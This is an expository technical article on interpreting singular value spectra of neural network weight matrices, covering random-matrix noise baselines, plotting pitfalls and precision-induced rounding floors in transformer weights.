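# Reading singular value spectra of neural network weight matrices

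## What a singular value spectrum is and why people read it

The singular value spectrum of a matrix is the list of factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs, from largest to smallest. A neural network consists mostly of weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one vector into another by multiplication. Their entries start out random, and training adjusts them. One weight matrix in a mid-sized language model can have more than sixteen million entries, too many to inspect one by one, but its spectrum has only about four thousand values and fits in a single plot. Researchers use these plots to judge how far they could compress a matrix without loss, or how much training has changed it.

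### The decomposition

The spectrum comes from the singular value decomposition, a factorisation that exists for every matrix. It splits a matrix W into a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input vector points along a direction v, multiplies the result by a number σ, and produces an output of that size along another direction u. The σ's are the singular values, which are never negative, and the paired directions v and u are the singular vectors. The v's all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the u's. An input exactly along v₂ therefore passes through only the second term. A matrix with m rows and n columns has as many singular values as the smaller of m and n.

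A small case shows the arithmetic. Let W have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The input (0.71, 0.71), which has length one, comes out as (2.12, 6.36), which has length 6.71. No other input of length one comes out longer. The input at right angles to it, (0.71, −0.71), comes out as (2.12, −0.71), with length 2.24, and no input of length one comes out shorter. The two outputs are again at right angles. So the singular values are 6.71 and 2.24, and W is the sum of two matrices:

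- the first term, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5);
- the second term, with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

Geometrically, W turns a circle of radius one into an ellipse whose half-axes are 6.71 and 2.24 long.

Singular values are easy to confuse with eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a square matrix scales a vector that keeps its direction. The eigenvalues of the W above are 3 and 5, neither of which is a singular value. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, however, are the squares of the singular values of W. Here WᵀW has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and its eigenvalues are 45 and 5.

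Some papers plot the singular values, and others plot their squares. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) shows histograms of the singular values for three language models. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) works with the squares. A ratio of 3 between two singular values becomes a ratio of 9 between their squares. On a logarithmic vertical axis, squaring doubles every slope, so two plots of the same matrix can appear to fall at different rates.

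### Rank, energy and the best smaller copy

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The example has rank two, and each of its two terms has rank one. A trained weight matrix almost always has the highest rank its shape allows, because training makes some singular values small but hardly ever exactly zero. Someone who calls a trained matrix "low-rank" usually means that many of its singular values are small. Effective-rank formulas are different ways of deciding what counts as small.

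The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the squared entries sum to 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50, and the squared singular values sum to 45 + 5 = 50. The first singular value accounts for 90% of the energy.

Energy matters because of an approximation theorem, usually named after Eckart and Young. Keeping the k terms with the largest singular values and dropping the others gives the rank-k matrix closest to W, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The error equals the energy of the dropped terms. In the example, keeping only the first term leaves an error of 5. Setting the first row of W to zero also gives a rank-one matrix, but with an error of 9.

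This theorem is the main reason people treat large singular values as the important ones, but it only guarantees the smallest error in the matrix's entries. A small error in the entries means a small average error in the outputs only if the inputs are equally large, on average, in every direction, and the inputs inside a trained network are not. If they are very large along some v, the term with that v can still contribute a lot to the output even when its singular value is modest. The best low-rank approximation of the matrix therefore may not be the one that best preserves what the network computes.

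### The matrices of a transformer

Most of the spectra in this literature come from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream through one weight matrix and adds its result back through another.

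The layers are of two kinds, attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between tokens, and each has several heads that work in parallel. In every head, the query and key weights determine how strongly one token draws on another, the value weights determine what the head takes from the other token, and the output weights write the result into the stream. MLPs process each token separately. The up-projection maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, and the down-projection maps those neurons back to the stream. Some models, including Llama, add a gate-projection that also reads from the stream, and multiply its output by that of the up-projection.

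An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. The shapes below (outputs × inputs) are for a model the size of BERT-base, an early language model with a 768-dimensional stream and 12 heads.

| Matrix | Reads from | Writes to | Whole layer | One head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value (each) | residual stream | heads | 768 × 768 | 64 × 768 |
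| Output | heads | residual stream | 768 × 768 | 768 × 64 |
| Up-projection | residual stream | MLP neurons | 3072 × 768 | – |
| Down-projection | MLP neurons | residual stream | 768 × 3072 | – |

The inner width of a head, 64 here, is called the head dimension. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has a 4096-dimensional stream and 32 heads, it is 128. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key head and one value head. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key and value heads, so its key and value matrices are 1024 × 4096, while its query matrix is still square. These differences matter when comparing spectra because square and non-square matrices have differently shaped spectra even when they contain only noise.

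Elhage and colleagues also show that a head's four matrices affect the network only through two products. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, describes what the head writes for a given input, and the QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, describes which tokens attend to which. In the model in the table, both products are 768 × 768, but their rank is at most 64 because the head has only 64 inner dimensions. At least 704 of each product's 768 singular values are therefore exactly zero, both before and after training. A running model never computes these products because doing so would waste computation. Analysts compute them because the spectra of the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights changes both matrices' spectra but not the head's behaviour.

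The residual stream also gives us a reason to look at singular values instead of entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour (they leave aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step between layers). Such a rotation changes nearly every entry of a weight matrix but none of its singular values.

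### Two ways to draw a spectrum

A scree plot shows the singular values, or their squares, against their position in the ordering. A histogram shows how many singular values fall into each range of sizes. Both plots below use the same ten made-up values.

```
Scree plot: size by position      Histogram: count by size

 1  ################## 9.0         0-1   #
 2  ######## 4.1                   1-2   ##
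 3  ######## 3.8                   2-3   ##
 4  ####### 3.5                    3-4   ###
 5  ###### 3.1                     4-5   #
 6  ##### 2.7                      5-6
 7  #### 2.2                       6-7
 8  ### 1.7                        7-8
 9  ## 1.1                         8-9
10  # 0.4                          9-10  #
```

The largest singular value is at the left of the scree plot but at the right of the histogram, which can confuse readers when a paper prints both. In this example, it makes up 28% of the sum of the singular values and 54% of the energy, so the spectrum looks moderately uneven when measured by the sum but dominated by one direction when measured by energy.

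Every scree plot slopes downward because the values are sorted from largest to smallest, so the downward slope alone is not evidence of anything. For a large matrix, a scree plot also gives little room to the largest values. Ten unusual values out of 4096 take up a quarter of one percent of the horizontal axis and look like a vertical stroke at the left edge. The plot also makes it hard to see where most of the values lie.

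A histogram shows that clearly and can be compared directly with theory. Staats and colleagues overlay their histograms with a dashed curve for the Marchenko–Pastur law, the formula for the spectrum of a large random matrix. Outliers can be easy to miss in a histogram, because a single one among 4096 values adds a bar of height one next to bars of forty or more. Some of their histograms also pool all the blocks of a model (a block is one attention layer with its MLP), which hides differences between blocks. In Pythia, an open family of language models, they find many more large singular values in block 20 than in block 2.

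A matrix's singular value spectrum does not include its singular vectors. Rotating all the matrix's outputs, or reversing the sign of every entry, makes the matrix do something quite different but leaves the spectrum unchanged.

### The scree test and its early correction

The scree plot, named after the rubble at the foot of a cliff, comes from factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities. In 1966 Raymond Cattell proposed plotting the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix in order and keeping those before the "elbow" where the curve flattens out. Raîche, Walls and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Graphical Solutions for Cattell's Scree Test*, count the test among the most used rules of its kind but say that a graph does not allow a clear decision. Cattell's student John Horn had already suggested a firmer standard in *A rationale and test for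 the number of factors in factor analysis* (1965), where he used random variables to estimate how much of each eigenvalue was due to sampling error. This grew into parallel analysis, in which one generates random data with the same number of people and variables as the real data and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data.

In Horn's own example, which McArdle (2016) retells, there were 65 variables and 297 people. The usual rule of keeping every eigenvalue above one gave 16 factors, and the comparison with random data left 9. The usual rule keeps too many because, in a finite sample, about half the eigenvalues of completely uncorrelated variables would be above one. Saccenti and Timmerman (2016), in *Considering Horn's Parallel Analysis from a Random Matrix Theory Point of View*, show that Horn's method is a proper statistical test for the first component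 but behaves unpredictably for higher ones.

### Three inferences from a spectrum

People use the spectrum of a weight matrix to conclude that few directions matter, that training has left structure in the matrix, or that particular directions mean something. Each conclusion needs a comparison with noise, for the same reason that Horn's factors did.

People usually base the claim that few directions matter on a steep scree plot or on a count of how many singular values hold most of the energy. They use the claim to support attempts to compress a model by dropping the smaller terms. But random matrices have uneven spectra as well. In a large square matrix of independent random entries, the larger half of the singular values holds about 89% of the energy, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. Finding a similar share in a trained network is therefore not, by itself, evidence of learned structure.

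Arguing that training has left structure in a weight matrix requires comparing its spectrum with a noise baseline. Weight matrices start out random, with spectra close to the Marchenko–Pastur curve, so Staats and colleagues take later departures from the curve as signs of learning. In block 20 of Pythia, they find that the value matrix develops strong outliers late in training, while the attention-output matrix stays closer to the curve. In BERT, Pythia and a Llama model, the query matrices depart further from the curve than the attention-output matrices do. Dewage and colleagues apply the same idea to 11 pretrained transformers. They label every squared singular value above an estimated upper limit for noise as signal, but describe the split as a diagnostic proxy, not as proof that everything below the limit is noise.

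If the estimated scale of the noise is too low, ordinary noise looks like structure. Staats and colleagues fit their curve to each matrix's own variance because regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero during training, has strongly affected some of the Llama matrices. A spectrum that matches the noise curve does not rule out learning, because training could rotate a matrix into a useful position without changing its spectrum.

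The boldest of the three conclusions people hope to draw is that a singular vector with a large singular value corresponds to something the network represents, perhaps a topic that a person could recognise from the tokens most closely associated with that direction. Staats and colleagues found indirect evidence for this by comparing the input directions of weight matrices with the main directions of variation in the vectors that enter those matrices. For the up-projection in block 10 of BERT, the best match (the largest dot product) exceeded 0.5 for singular vectors at both extremes of the spectrum and was much lower in between. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would give a best match of a little over 0.1, so chance does not explain the result. But the result shows only that the matrix and its inputs have adapted to each other, not that the directions have meanings a person could name.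 Even a random matrix has singular vectors, and a reader may well find a theme in the tokens nearest to a random direction.

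## What the spectrum of a random matrix looks like

The histogram of singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers is nearly the same for every draw. It closely follows a curve that depends only on the shape of the matrix and the variance of its entries. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published the formula for this curve in 1967.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Let W have m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n. (A matrix with more rows than columns has the same singular values as its transpose, so the law covers it too.) If the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², then for large m and n the singular values fill the range from

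σ√n · (1 − √(m/n))  to  σ√n · (1 + √(m/n)).

Write t for a singular value divided by σ√n, and a and b for the two brackets above. The density of t, which gives the height of the histogram, is

p(t) = (n/m) · √((b² − t²)(t² − a²)) / (πt)  for t between a and b, and zero elsewhere.

The version of the theorem in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) also requires all entries to come from the same distribution and to have a finite fourth moment, which limits how often very large entries occur. The distribution need not be Gaussian; uniformly distributed entries with the same variance give the same curve.

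### Why noise spreads singular values out

Noise favours no direction, yet a random matrix W stretches some directions more than others. Each row of W has a length close to σ√n, and any two rows are nearly at right angles. If the rows were exactly equal in length and exactly at right angles, every singular value would be σ√n. The singular values spread out because the rows deviate slightly from these conditions.

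If two rows of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, their squared singular values are 1.1 and 0.9, because an input pointing midway between the rows produces a larger output than one at right angles to it. In a 768 × 768 noise matrix, the cosine between two rows is typically about 0.036 in size, but there are 294,528 pairs of rows. Many of these small overlaps add up for some input directions and cancel for others. The squared singular values of an m × n noise matrix have a mean of σ²n and a standard deviation of √(m/n) times that mean. Adding columns brings the rows closer to right angles and makes the spectrum narrower relative to its mean.

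Noise also keeps neighbouring singular values apart. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, treat the updates of a weight matrix during training as partly random. Each squared singular value xᵢ then moves by a random amount and is also pushed away from every other value xⱼ in proportion to 1/(xᵢ − xⱼ). The push grows as two values approach each other, so they cannot stay equal. This kind of process is called Dyson Brownian motion, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who introduced it.

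Aarts and his co-authors tested the idea on restricted Boltzmann machines, small two-layer generative models, with ten units per layer. The ideal solution contained four pairs of equal eigenvalues. They trained 7,500 models for each combination of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update), and the eigenvalues in each pair came out unequal. The gaps within pairs followed the Wigner surmise, a formula from random matrix theory under which very small gaps are rare. The average gap grew with the square root of the learning rate divided by the batch size, which measures how noisy the training is. Training noise alone can therefore make a scree plot descend smoothly, with no two values equal.

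### A square matrix and a 1:4 matrix

For a square matrix, m/n is 1, so the singular values run from 0 to 2σ√n and the density simplifies to √(4 − t²)/π, whose graph is a quarter-circle up to the scale of the axes. A matrix with four times as many columns as rows has √(m/n) = 0.5, so its singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5 times σ√n. The percentages below follow from the density.

```
Share of singular values by size (in units of σ√n)

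             Square (768 × 768)       1:4 (768 × 3072)
0.00-0.25    ################ 16%
0.25-0.50    ################ 16%
0.50-0.75    ############### 15%      ######################## 24%
0.75-1.00    ############## 14%       ################################ 32%
1.00-1.25    ############# 13%        ############################ 28%
1.25-1.50    ############ 12%         ################# 17%
1.50-1.75    ######### 9%
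1.75-2.00    ##### 5%
```

The largest singular value is usually more than a thousand times the smallest in the square matrix, but only about three times the smallest in the 1:4 matrix. The larger half of the singular values holds 89% of the energy in a square matrix and 71% in the 1:4 matrix.

Both shapes occur in BERT-base, where the whole-layer attention matrices are square and the MLP matrices have a ratio of 1:4. Before any training, the attention matrices already have many singular values near zero and the MLP matrices have none. Someone who saw only the trained model could easily conclude that training had made attention low-rank and left the MLPs at full rank. The query matrix of a single head, at 64 × 768, starts out narrower still, between 0.71 and 1.29. (The products of two random matrices, such as an untrained head's OV matrix, follow a different law.)

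*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a matrix's shape affects methods that judge how well a layer is trained by how far its spectrum stretches towards large values. In the paper's example, the last layer of an image classifier is a 512 × 100 matrix. Its shape keeps the spectrum compact, so these methods may rate the layer as poorly trained even when it is not. The paper proposes cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns, then pooling the spectra of each matrix's blocks before comparing layers.

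A lack of near-zero singular values is weak evidence that a layer is well trained. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning based on weight spectra, reports that well-trained rectangular layers generally have no zero singular values, but the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the same for rectangular random matrices.

### How sharp the edge is

The edges are exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite noise matrix, the largest singular value varies around the upper edge from draw to draw, and the Tracy–Widom distribution describes this variation. The size of the variation relative to the edge shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/3) as the matrix grows with its aspect ratio fixed.

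For a 768 × 768 Gaussian matrix, the largest singular value is on average about 0.5% below the edge, with a standard deviation of about 0.5%. It is above the edge in roughly one matrix out of six, and more than 0.8% above it in only one out of a hundred. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, one out of a hundred is more than 0.25% above the edge.

A single value slightly outside the edge is therefore weak evidence of structure, and it becomes weaker when someone checks many matrices. If all 72 weight matrices in BERT-base's attention and MLP layers were pure noise, about twelve would still have a singular value above the edge. A value 5% beyond the edge is stronger evidence at these sizes, because chance variation would almost never produce it in matrices that satisfy the law's assumptions. All these percentages assume a known σ, and an error in estimating σ can easily exceed them.

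### What breaks the law without a learned feature

If a spectrum clearly departs from the law, at least one of the law's assumptions is false. This can happen even if the network has learned nothing.

**A non-zero mean** adds one large singular value. Shifting every entry by μ adds a matrix with a single non-zero singular value, μ√(mn), and singular vectors that each have equal entries. This value grows much faster with matrix size than the edge of the bulk does, so in a large matrix even a small shift produces an outlier. In a 768 × 768 matrix, the outlier leaves the bulk once the mean exceeds 3.6% of the standard deviation. At 10%, it is at 3.13σ√n, compared with an edge of 2σ√n, and the rest of the spectrum hardly moves. Subtracting the mean from all entries removes the outlier.

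**Rows or columns of unequal scale** widen the spectrum. If the scales vary moderately across many rows, the upper edge moves up, the lower values move down, and the histogram no longer fits the formula for any single σ. If only a few rows are much larger than the others, each can produce an outlier. Doubling one row of a 768 × 3072 noise matrix creates a singular value of about 2.08σ√n, well above the edge at 1.5σ√n. Unequal scales can also come from how the matrix was prepared for analysis. Layer normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate of the stream by a gain, and analysts often fold these gains into the next weight matrix, which rescales its columns by different amounts.

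**Heavy-tailed entries**, which are extremely large much more often than Gaussian ones, extend the spectrum upwards. A single entry of size E, taken alone, is a rank-one matrix with singular value E. In a 768 × 768 matrix, it produces an outlier once it exceeds about 28 standard deviations, a size that heavy-tailed entries can reach but Gaussian entries in practice never do. If the probability of an entry larger than x falls off as x to the power −k, the largest of the n² entries in a square matrix grows as n to the power 2/k. For k below 4, this is faster than the edge, which grows as √n, so larger matrices have more and more values beyond the edge. This is why the theorem needs a finite fourth moment. Heavy tails are also one reason Dewage and colleagues give for calling their noise limit for trained transformers only approximate.

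**Orthogonal initialisation** starts a network from random matrices whose rows are orthogonal and equally long. All the singular values of such a matrix are equal, so the histogram is a single bar and the scree plot is flat. Although the directions are random, the entries are not independent of one another, so the Marchenko–Pastur law does not apply. Noisy updates during training then spread the singular values out, so a spectrum that comes to look more like Marchenko–Pastur is moving away from its starting point.

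**Weight decay**, which multiplies all weights by a number slightly below one at every step, moves the bulk towards zero. On pure noise it shrinks the whole spectrum by one factor, and the law still fits with a smaller σ. If the gradient keeps restoring some part of the matrix, that part can produce an outlier as the noise shrinks. For example, a fixed term of strength 0.8σ√n in a square noise matrix is initially too weak to produce an outlier. A decay of 0.01% per step shrinks the noise to 37% of its initial scale after 10,000 steps. The edge is then at 0.74σ√n, and the fixed term produces an outlier at 0.97σ√n although it has not grown. Berlyand and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with an added penalty on squared weights. Under their assumptions, the random-like part vanishes in the limit of long training, and the persistent outliers settle at stable values.

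### The shuffled baseline

A shuffled baseline tests for some of these causes. One randomly permutes all the entries of the trained matrix, recomputes the singular values, and compares them with the original spectrum. Shuffling keeps the same set of entries, and so the same mean, variance, energy and any heavy tail, but destroys their arrangement, including correlations between rows, low-rank patterns and differences in scale between rows or columns.

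An outlier singular value that disappears when the matrix's entries are shuffled depended on how those entries were arranged. It may reflect a learned feature or just a single oversized row. Shuffling entries only within each row would distinguish the two cases, because it preserves the scale of each row. An outlier that survives a full shuffle comes from the values of the entries, usually a non-zero mean or a few huge weights.

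Those surviving outliers are one reason a shuffled spectrum can differ from the formula. At small sizes, the shuffled spectrum also has a blurred edge, as it would for any finite matrix. Shuffling also spreads the energy of the original outliers over the whole matrix. If the outliers held 20% of the energy, the upper edge of the shuffled bulk will be about 12% higher than that of the noise alone, and weaker outliers in the original spectrum may fall below it.

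Outliers that survive shuffling can still be informative about a network. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) calls them correlation traps and counts those that exceed the Marchenko–Pastur edge by more than a Tracy–Widom margin. In grokking, a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. If training continues much longer, performance on new data can collapse, and the traps appear during this collapse. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) plots the number of traps across a network's three layers and finds that test accuracy falls as the count rises.

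*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) attributes these outliers to a few weights that training has made abnormally large. In these networks, values beyond the edge accompany a failure to generalise, but *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks* also reports that some traps are harmless.

### How spectra leave the law during training

*Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024) follows the process in a very small GPT with four attention blocks of four heads each. Each head's key matrix is 64 × 16, the 1:4 shape described above, and its entries start out uniformly distributed. At several points in training, the study fits a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the squared singular values. The two fitted numbers are the variance and the area under the curve, which is the share of the spectrum that the curve accounts for. The values below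 are for a key matrix in the first layer.

| Training step | Share under the curve | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The law describes the matrix almost perfectly at the start of training. By step 5,000, about a fifth of the spectrum has moved into a tail of larger values. In the study's other examples, the tail holds 15% to 25% of the spectrum. These matrices are tiny, so a fifth of the spectrum is only about three of 16 singular values.

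The variance column shows that the part of the spectrum that still fits the law has more than doubled in variance, so its upper edge, measured in singular values, has risen by about half. The bulk is therefore not simply noise left over from initialisation. Random updates could have enlarged it, and so could learning spread over many directions, but the fit cannot distinguish between the two. The gaps between neighbouring values still follow the Wigner surmise after training, so a matrix can pass that test of randomness even when a fifth of its spectrum does not fit the law.

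*From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar sequence in a GPT-2 model trained on Shakespeare, a vision transformer and an MLP. The paper's histogram matches the law almost exactly at initialisation. After 200 batches there are more values near the edge than the law predicts, and after 400 there is a lasting shoulder of large singular values beyond the edge.

Olsen and colleagues also derive equations for how each singular value moves, which include the repulsion described earlier. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes this derivation as rigorous and the earlier one by Aarts and colleagues as heuristic. However, the derivation holds only if the training noise is equally strong in every direction, and Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that real training noise is not. Their equations track the eight largest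 singular values of an MLP layer well for about 300 batches, then drift away from the measured values. Their formula for the final spectrum gets the rough shape of the tail right but predicts far too few large values, which they attribute to the noise assumption. The formula itself may also contribute, because it falls off as fast as a Gaussian at large singular values, although they describe it as having power-law tails.

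Spectra within one trained model can depart from the law by very different amounts. Berlyand and colleagues show two projection matrices from the same vision transformer. The law covers 99.73% of the first matrix's spectrum with a fitting error of 0.01, but only 73% of the second's with an error of 0.74.

### Why agreement with the law does not prove randomness

The first of those two matrices might seem to be essentially noise. In *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2024) find that most singular values in image-recognition networks still follow random-matrix predictions after training. They suggest, more cautiously, that large parts of the weights remain random.

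The law concerns only the singular values, so a matrix with exactly the spectrum of noise could still have 768 pairs of singular vectors that each connect a meaningful input to a useful output. Thamm and colleagues partly address this by also checking the entries of the singular vectors, which for a random vector should follow a bell curve (the Porter–Thomas distribution). They find significant deviations only in the vectors with the largest singular values. This check can detect a direction concentrated on a few neurons, but it could miss a learned direction that involves hundreds of neurons in varying amounts.

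Learning can also make a spectrum flatter than that of noise. Suppose a layer has learned 768 equally strong features, each with its own input direction and output direction. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. Every singular value is then the same, so the scree plot is a horizontal line with no outliers, even though the entire matrix consists of learned features. An untrained matrix with orthogonal initialisation has an identical spectrum.

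The problem is harder to spot when a matrix mixes learned features with noise. If we add Gaussian noise with the same energy to this layer, the largest singular value of the result is about 2.60 times the common strength of the features, while pure noise with the same total energy would reach 2.83 times that strength. The singular values extend down to zero in both cases, so a search for values beyond the noise edge would find nothing, even though learned features make up half the matrix's energy.

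## How the choice of axes changes what a plot seems to show

The scree plot of a single matrix, even one of pure noise, can look like a gentle slope, a cliff or a plateau, depending on whether the axes are linear or logarithmic. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 0.001 to 0.01 is the same as the distance from 1 to 10.

### One noise matrix on three sets of axes

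The values below are for a 1024 × 1024 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with σ√n = 1, which puts the upper edge at 2. They follow from the Marchenko–Pastur law, except the last, which is the median over many random draws. The bars show each point's height on a linear vertical axis and on a logarithmic one that runs from 0.0005 to 2.

```
Position  Value    Linear height         Log height
    1     1.99     ####################  ####################
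  128     1.55     ################      ###################
  256     1.27     #############         ###################
  384     1.03     ##########            ##################
  512     0.81     ########              ##################
  640     0.60     ######                #################
  768     0.40     ####                  ################
  896     0.20     ##                    ##############
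 1024     0.0005
```

On linear axes, the curve falls slightly faster at the start, then declines in a nearly straight line to zero. It shows no obvious cutoff for how many singular values to count.

Semi-log axes show position on a linear scale and value on a logarithmic scale. The first 896 values now span only 28% of the height, and the curve then drops steeply. The value is 0.038 at position 1000 and 0.007 at position 1020. The last 24 values take up about half the height of the plot but only 2% of its width. This drop makes the matrix look rank-deficient, although it has full rank.

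The depth of the cliff is mostly due to chance. The smallest singular value is below 0.0001 in 10% of draws and above 0.0013 in another 10%, so the smallest values of two noise matrices of the same size can easily differ by a factor of ten. The cliff in noise is also less abrupt than it looks, because a singular value halves only when its distance from the end of the spectrum halves. By contrast, the spectrum of a rank-deficient matrix drops by several powers of ten between one value and the next.

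A 1:4 noise matrix has no such cliff, because its smallest singular value is still about a third of its largest.

Log-log axes make the position logarithmic as well. Each row below doubles the position, which is the same horizontal distance every time.

```
Position  Log height
    1     ####################
    2     ####################
    4     ####################
    8     ####################
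   16     ####################
   32     ####################
   64     ####################
  128     ###################
  256     ###################
  512     ##################
 1024
```

The first hundred values now fill two thirds of the width and lose less than a fifth of their size. Almost 90% of the drop occurs in the last tenth of the width. The result is a plateau with a knee at several hundred, which someone could mistake for the number of directions the network uses. The knee depends on the size of the matrix: in a 4096 × 4096 noise matrix it would be at a position four times as high. (A straight, sloping stretch on log-log axes is the usual sign of a power law, a claim that needs tests of its own.)

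### A disputed plot of an attention head

In 2022 two researchers looked for readable meanings in the singular vectors of the weight matrices of GPT-2-medium, a language model with a 1024-dimensional residual stream and a head dimension of 64. They plotted the singular values of one head's OV matrix on a logarithmic axis. That matrix is 1024 × 1024, but its rank is at most 64, so at least 960 of its singular values are zero. A computer returns tiny rounding errors instead of exact zeros, so the axis had to extend far enough down to show them.

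This left little room for the real values. If they run from 10 to 0.6 and the vertical axis goes down to 10⁻⁷, they occupy the top 15% of the height and the leftmost 6% of the width, so they look like a short flat line followed by a very deep drop.

One reader concluded that nearly all the singular values were either about 10 or about 0, which would make the matrix approximately a projection, a matrix that keeps some directions and deletes the rest. That would have been a problem for the whole analysis, because when several singular values are equal, any rotation of their singular vectors within the space they span gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are only close, a little noise in the weights can mix the vectors, and then there is no reason to expect each one to have its own meaning.

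Another reader objected that the values beyond the 64th were zero by construction and made all the others look identical. This reader suspected that the first few were much larger than the rest, and tentatively preferred a linear axis for spectra.

The author who replied agreed that the graph was misleading and replaced it with one that stopped at the 64th value. In the new plot, the singular values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with a faster drop over the first few. The matrix had looked like a near-projection because of the axis. The author kept the logarithmic scale, reasoning that spectra are usually exponentials or power laws.

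Cutting the plot off at position 64 probably helped more than a linear vertical scale would have. With all 1024 positions plotted, a linear scale would have separated the real values vertically but still squeezed them into the leftmost 6% of the width.

The author's reply that the values were reasonably spaced on the logarithmic scale only partly resolves the worry about mixed singular vectors. An exponential decline from 10 to 0.6 does make each value about 4% smaller than the one before, but whether two singular vectors mix depends on the absolute gap between their singular values, relative to the size of the disturbance. That gap would be about 0.44 at the top of this spectrum and 0.03 at the bottom, so a disturbance too weak to affect the first few vectors could still mix the last ones. A logarithmic axis hides this difference because it draws both gaps at the same height.

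The researchers also took the slow decline as some evidence that the head uses most of the space available to it. The rate of decline could support this, but only in comparison with an untrained head. The number of nonzero values cannot support it. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* points out for QK matrices that a product of random weights also has as many nonzero values as the head dimension.

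### Rounding floors

Computers store weights with limited precision, and singular values below the resulting error carry no information about the network. *Conditioning*, a page in Netlib's library of numerical software, states that adding an error to a matrix can change any singular value by at most ε, where ε is the largest singular value of the error. This is harmless for large values, but a singular value of 10⁻⁵ that is known only to within 10⁻⁴ has no correct leading digits.

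The float32 format keeps 24 significant bits, so rounding changes a number by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. Together, the rounding errors in a matrix's entries behave much like a small noise matrix. In an OV matrix whose singular values decline exponentially from 10 to 0.6, storing the entries in float32 would create false singular values of up to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The multiplication and the decomposition routine add further errors, which typically raise these false values to around 10⁻⁶.

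Many released models use bfloat16 instead, which keeps only 8 significant bits. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), the nearest bfloat16 values on either side of a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away. Rounding the entries of the same OV matrix to bfloat16 produces errors of about 0.15% of a typical entry and raises the floor to about 0.003. This shrinks the drop after the 64th value from about six powers of ten to just over two.

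The 960 false values start near 0.003 and fall along the same curve as the noise matrix above, so they can pass for a long tail of weak but real directions. *Small singular values can increase in lower precision* (Boutsikas, Drineas and Ipsen, 2023) explains why rounding raises these values. In the directions that the original matrix does not use, the rounded matrix contains only rounding error, which has singular values of its own. The paper proves lower bounds for the smallest singular values after rounding, provided that a gap separates them from the rest. In its motivating example, converting the matrix from double to single precision raises the smallest value from about 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻⁸ and hardly changes the large values.

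Software, like a person reading the plot, can count the false singular values as real. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, computes rank by counting singular values above a tolerance that depends on the number format. For the bfloat16 product loaded into float32, the tolerance is about 0.0012, which is below many of the false values, so NumPy would report a rank of more than 500 for a head whose rank can be at most 64.

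Rounding the output and value weights before multiplying them does not cause this problem. Each rounded factor still has an inner width of 64, so if their product is computed and kept in float32, it still has rank 64 down to the float32 floor. The order in which an analyst converted the number format and multiplied the weights therefore matters.

The floor is a larger problem for the changes that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) makes to a matrix, because rounding errors scale with the weights and the change may be much smaller than the weights. If the change is 1% of their size, rounding both the old and the new matrix to bfloat16 adds noise about a fifth as large as the change. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) simulates this noise for pairs of released models and reports what share of the singular values lies above it. For three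 of the changes, one in a Qwen model and two in later training stages of OLMo 2, much of what looks like a long tail may be rounding error.

The simulation probably overstates the noise when weights barely move, because both versions of a weight can round to the same number, which makes the stored difference exactly zero. Altaf therefore also counts the zero entries. He added this check after a first round of training runs that kept the weights in bfloat16. In those runs, 77–98% of the weights never changed, and the apparent update resulted from rounding.

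### Squares and normalisation

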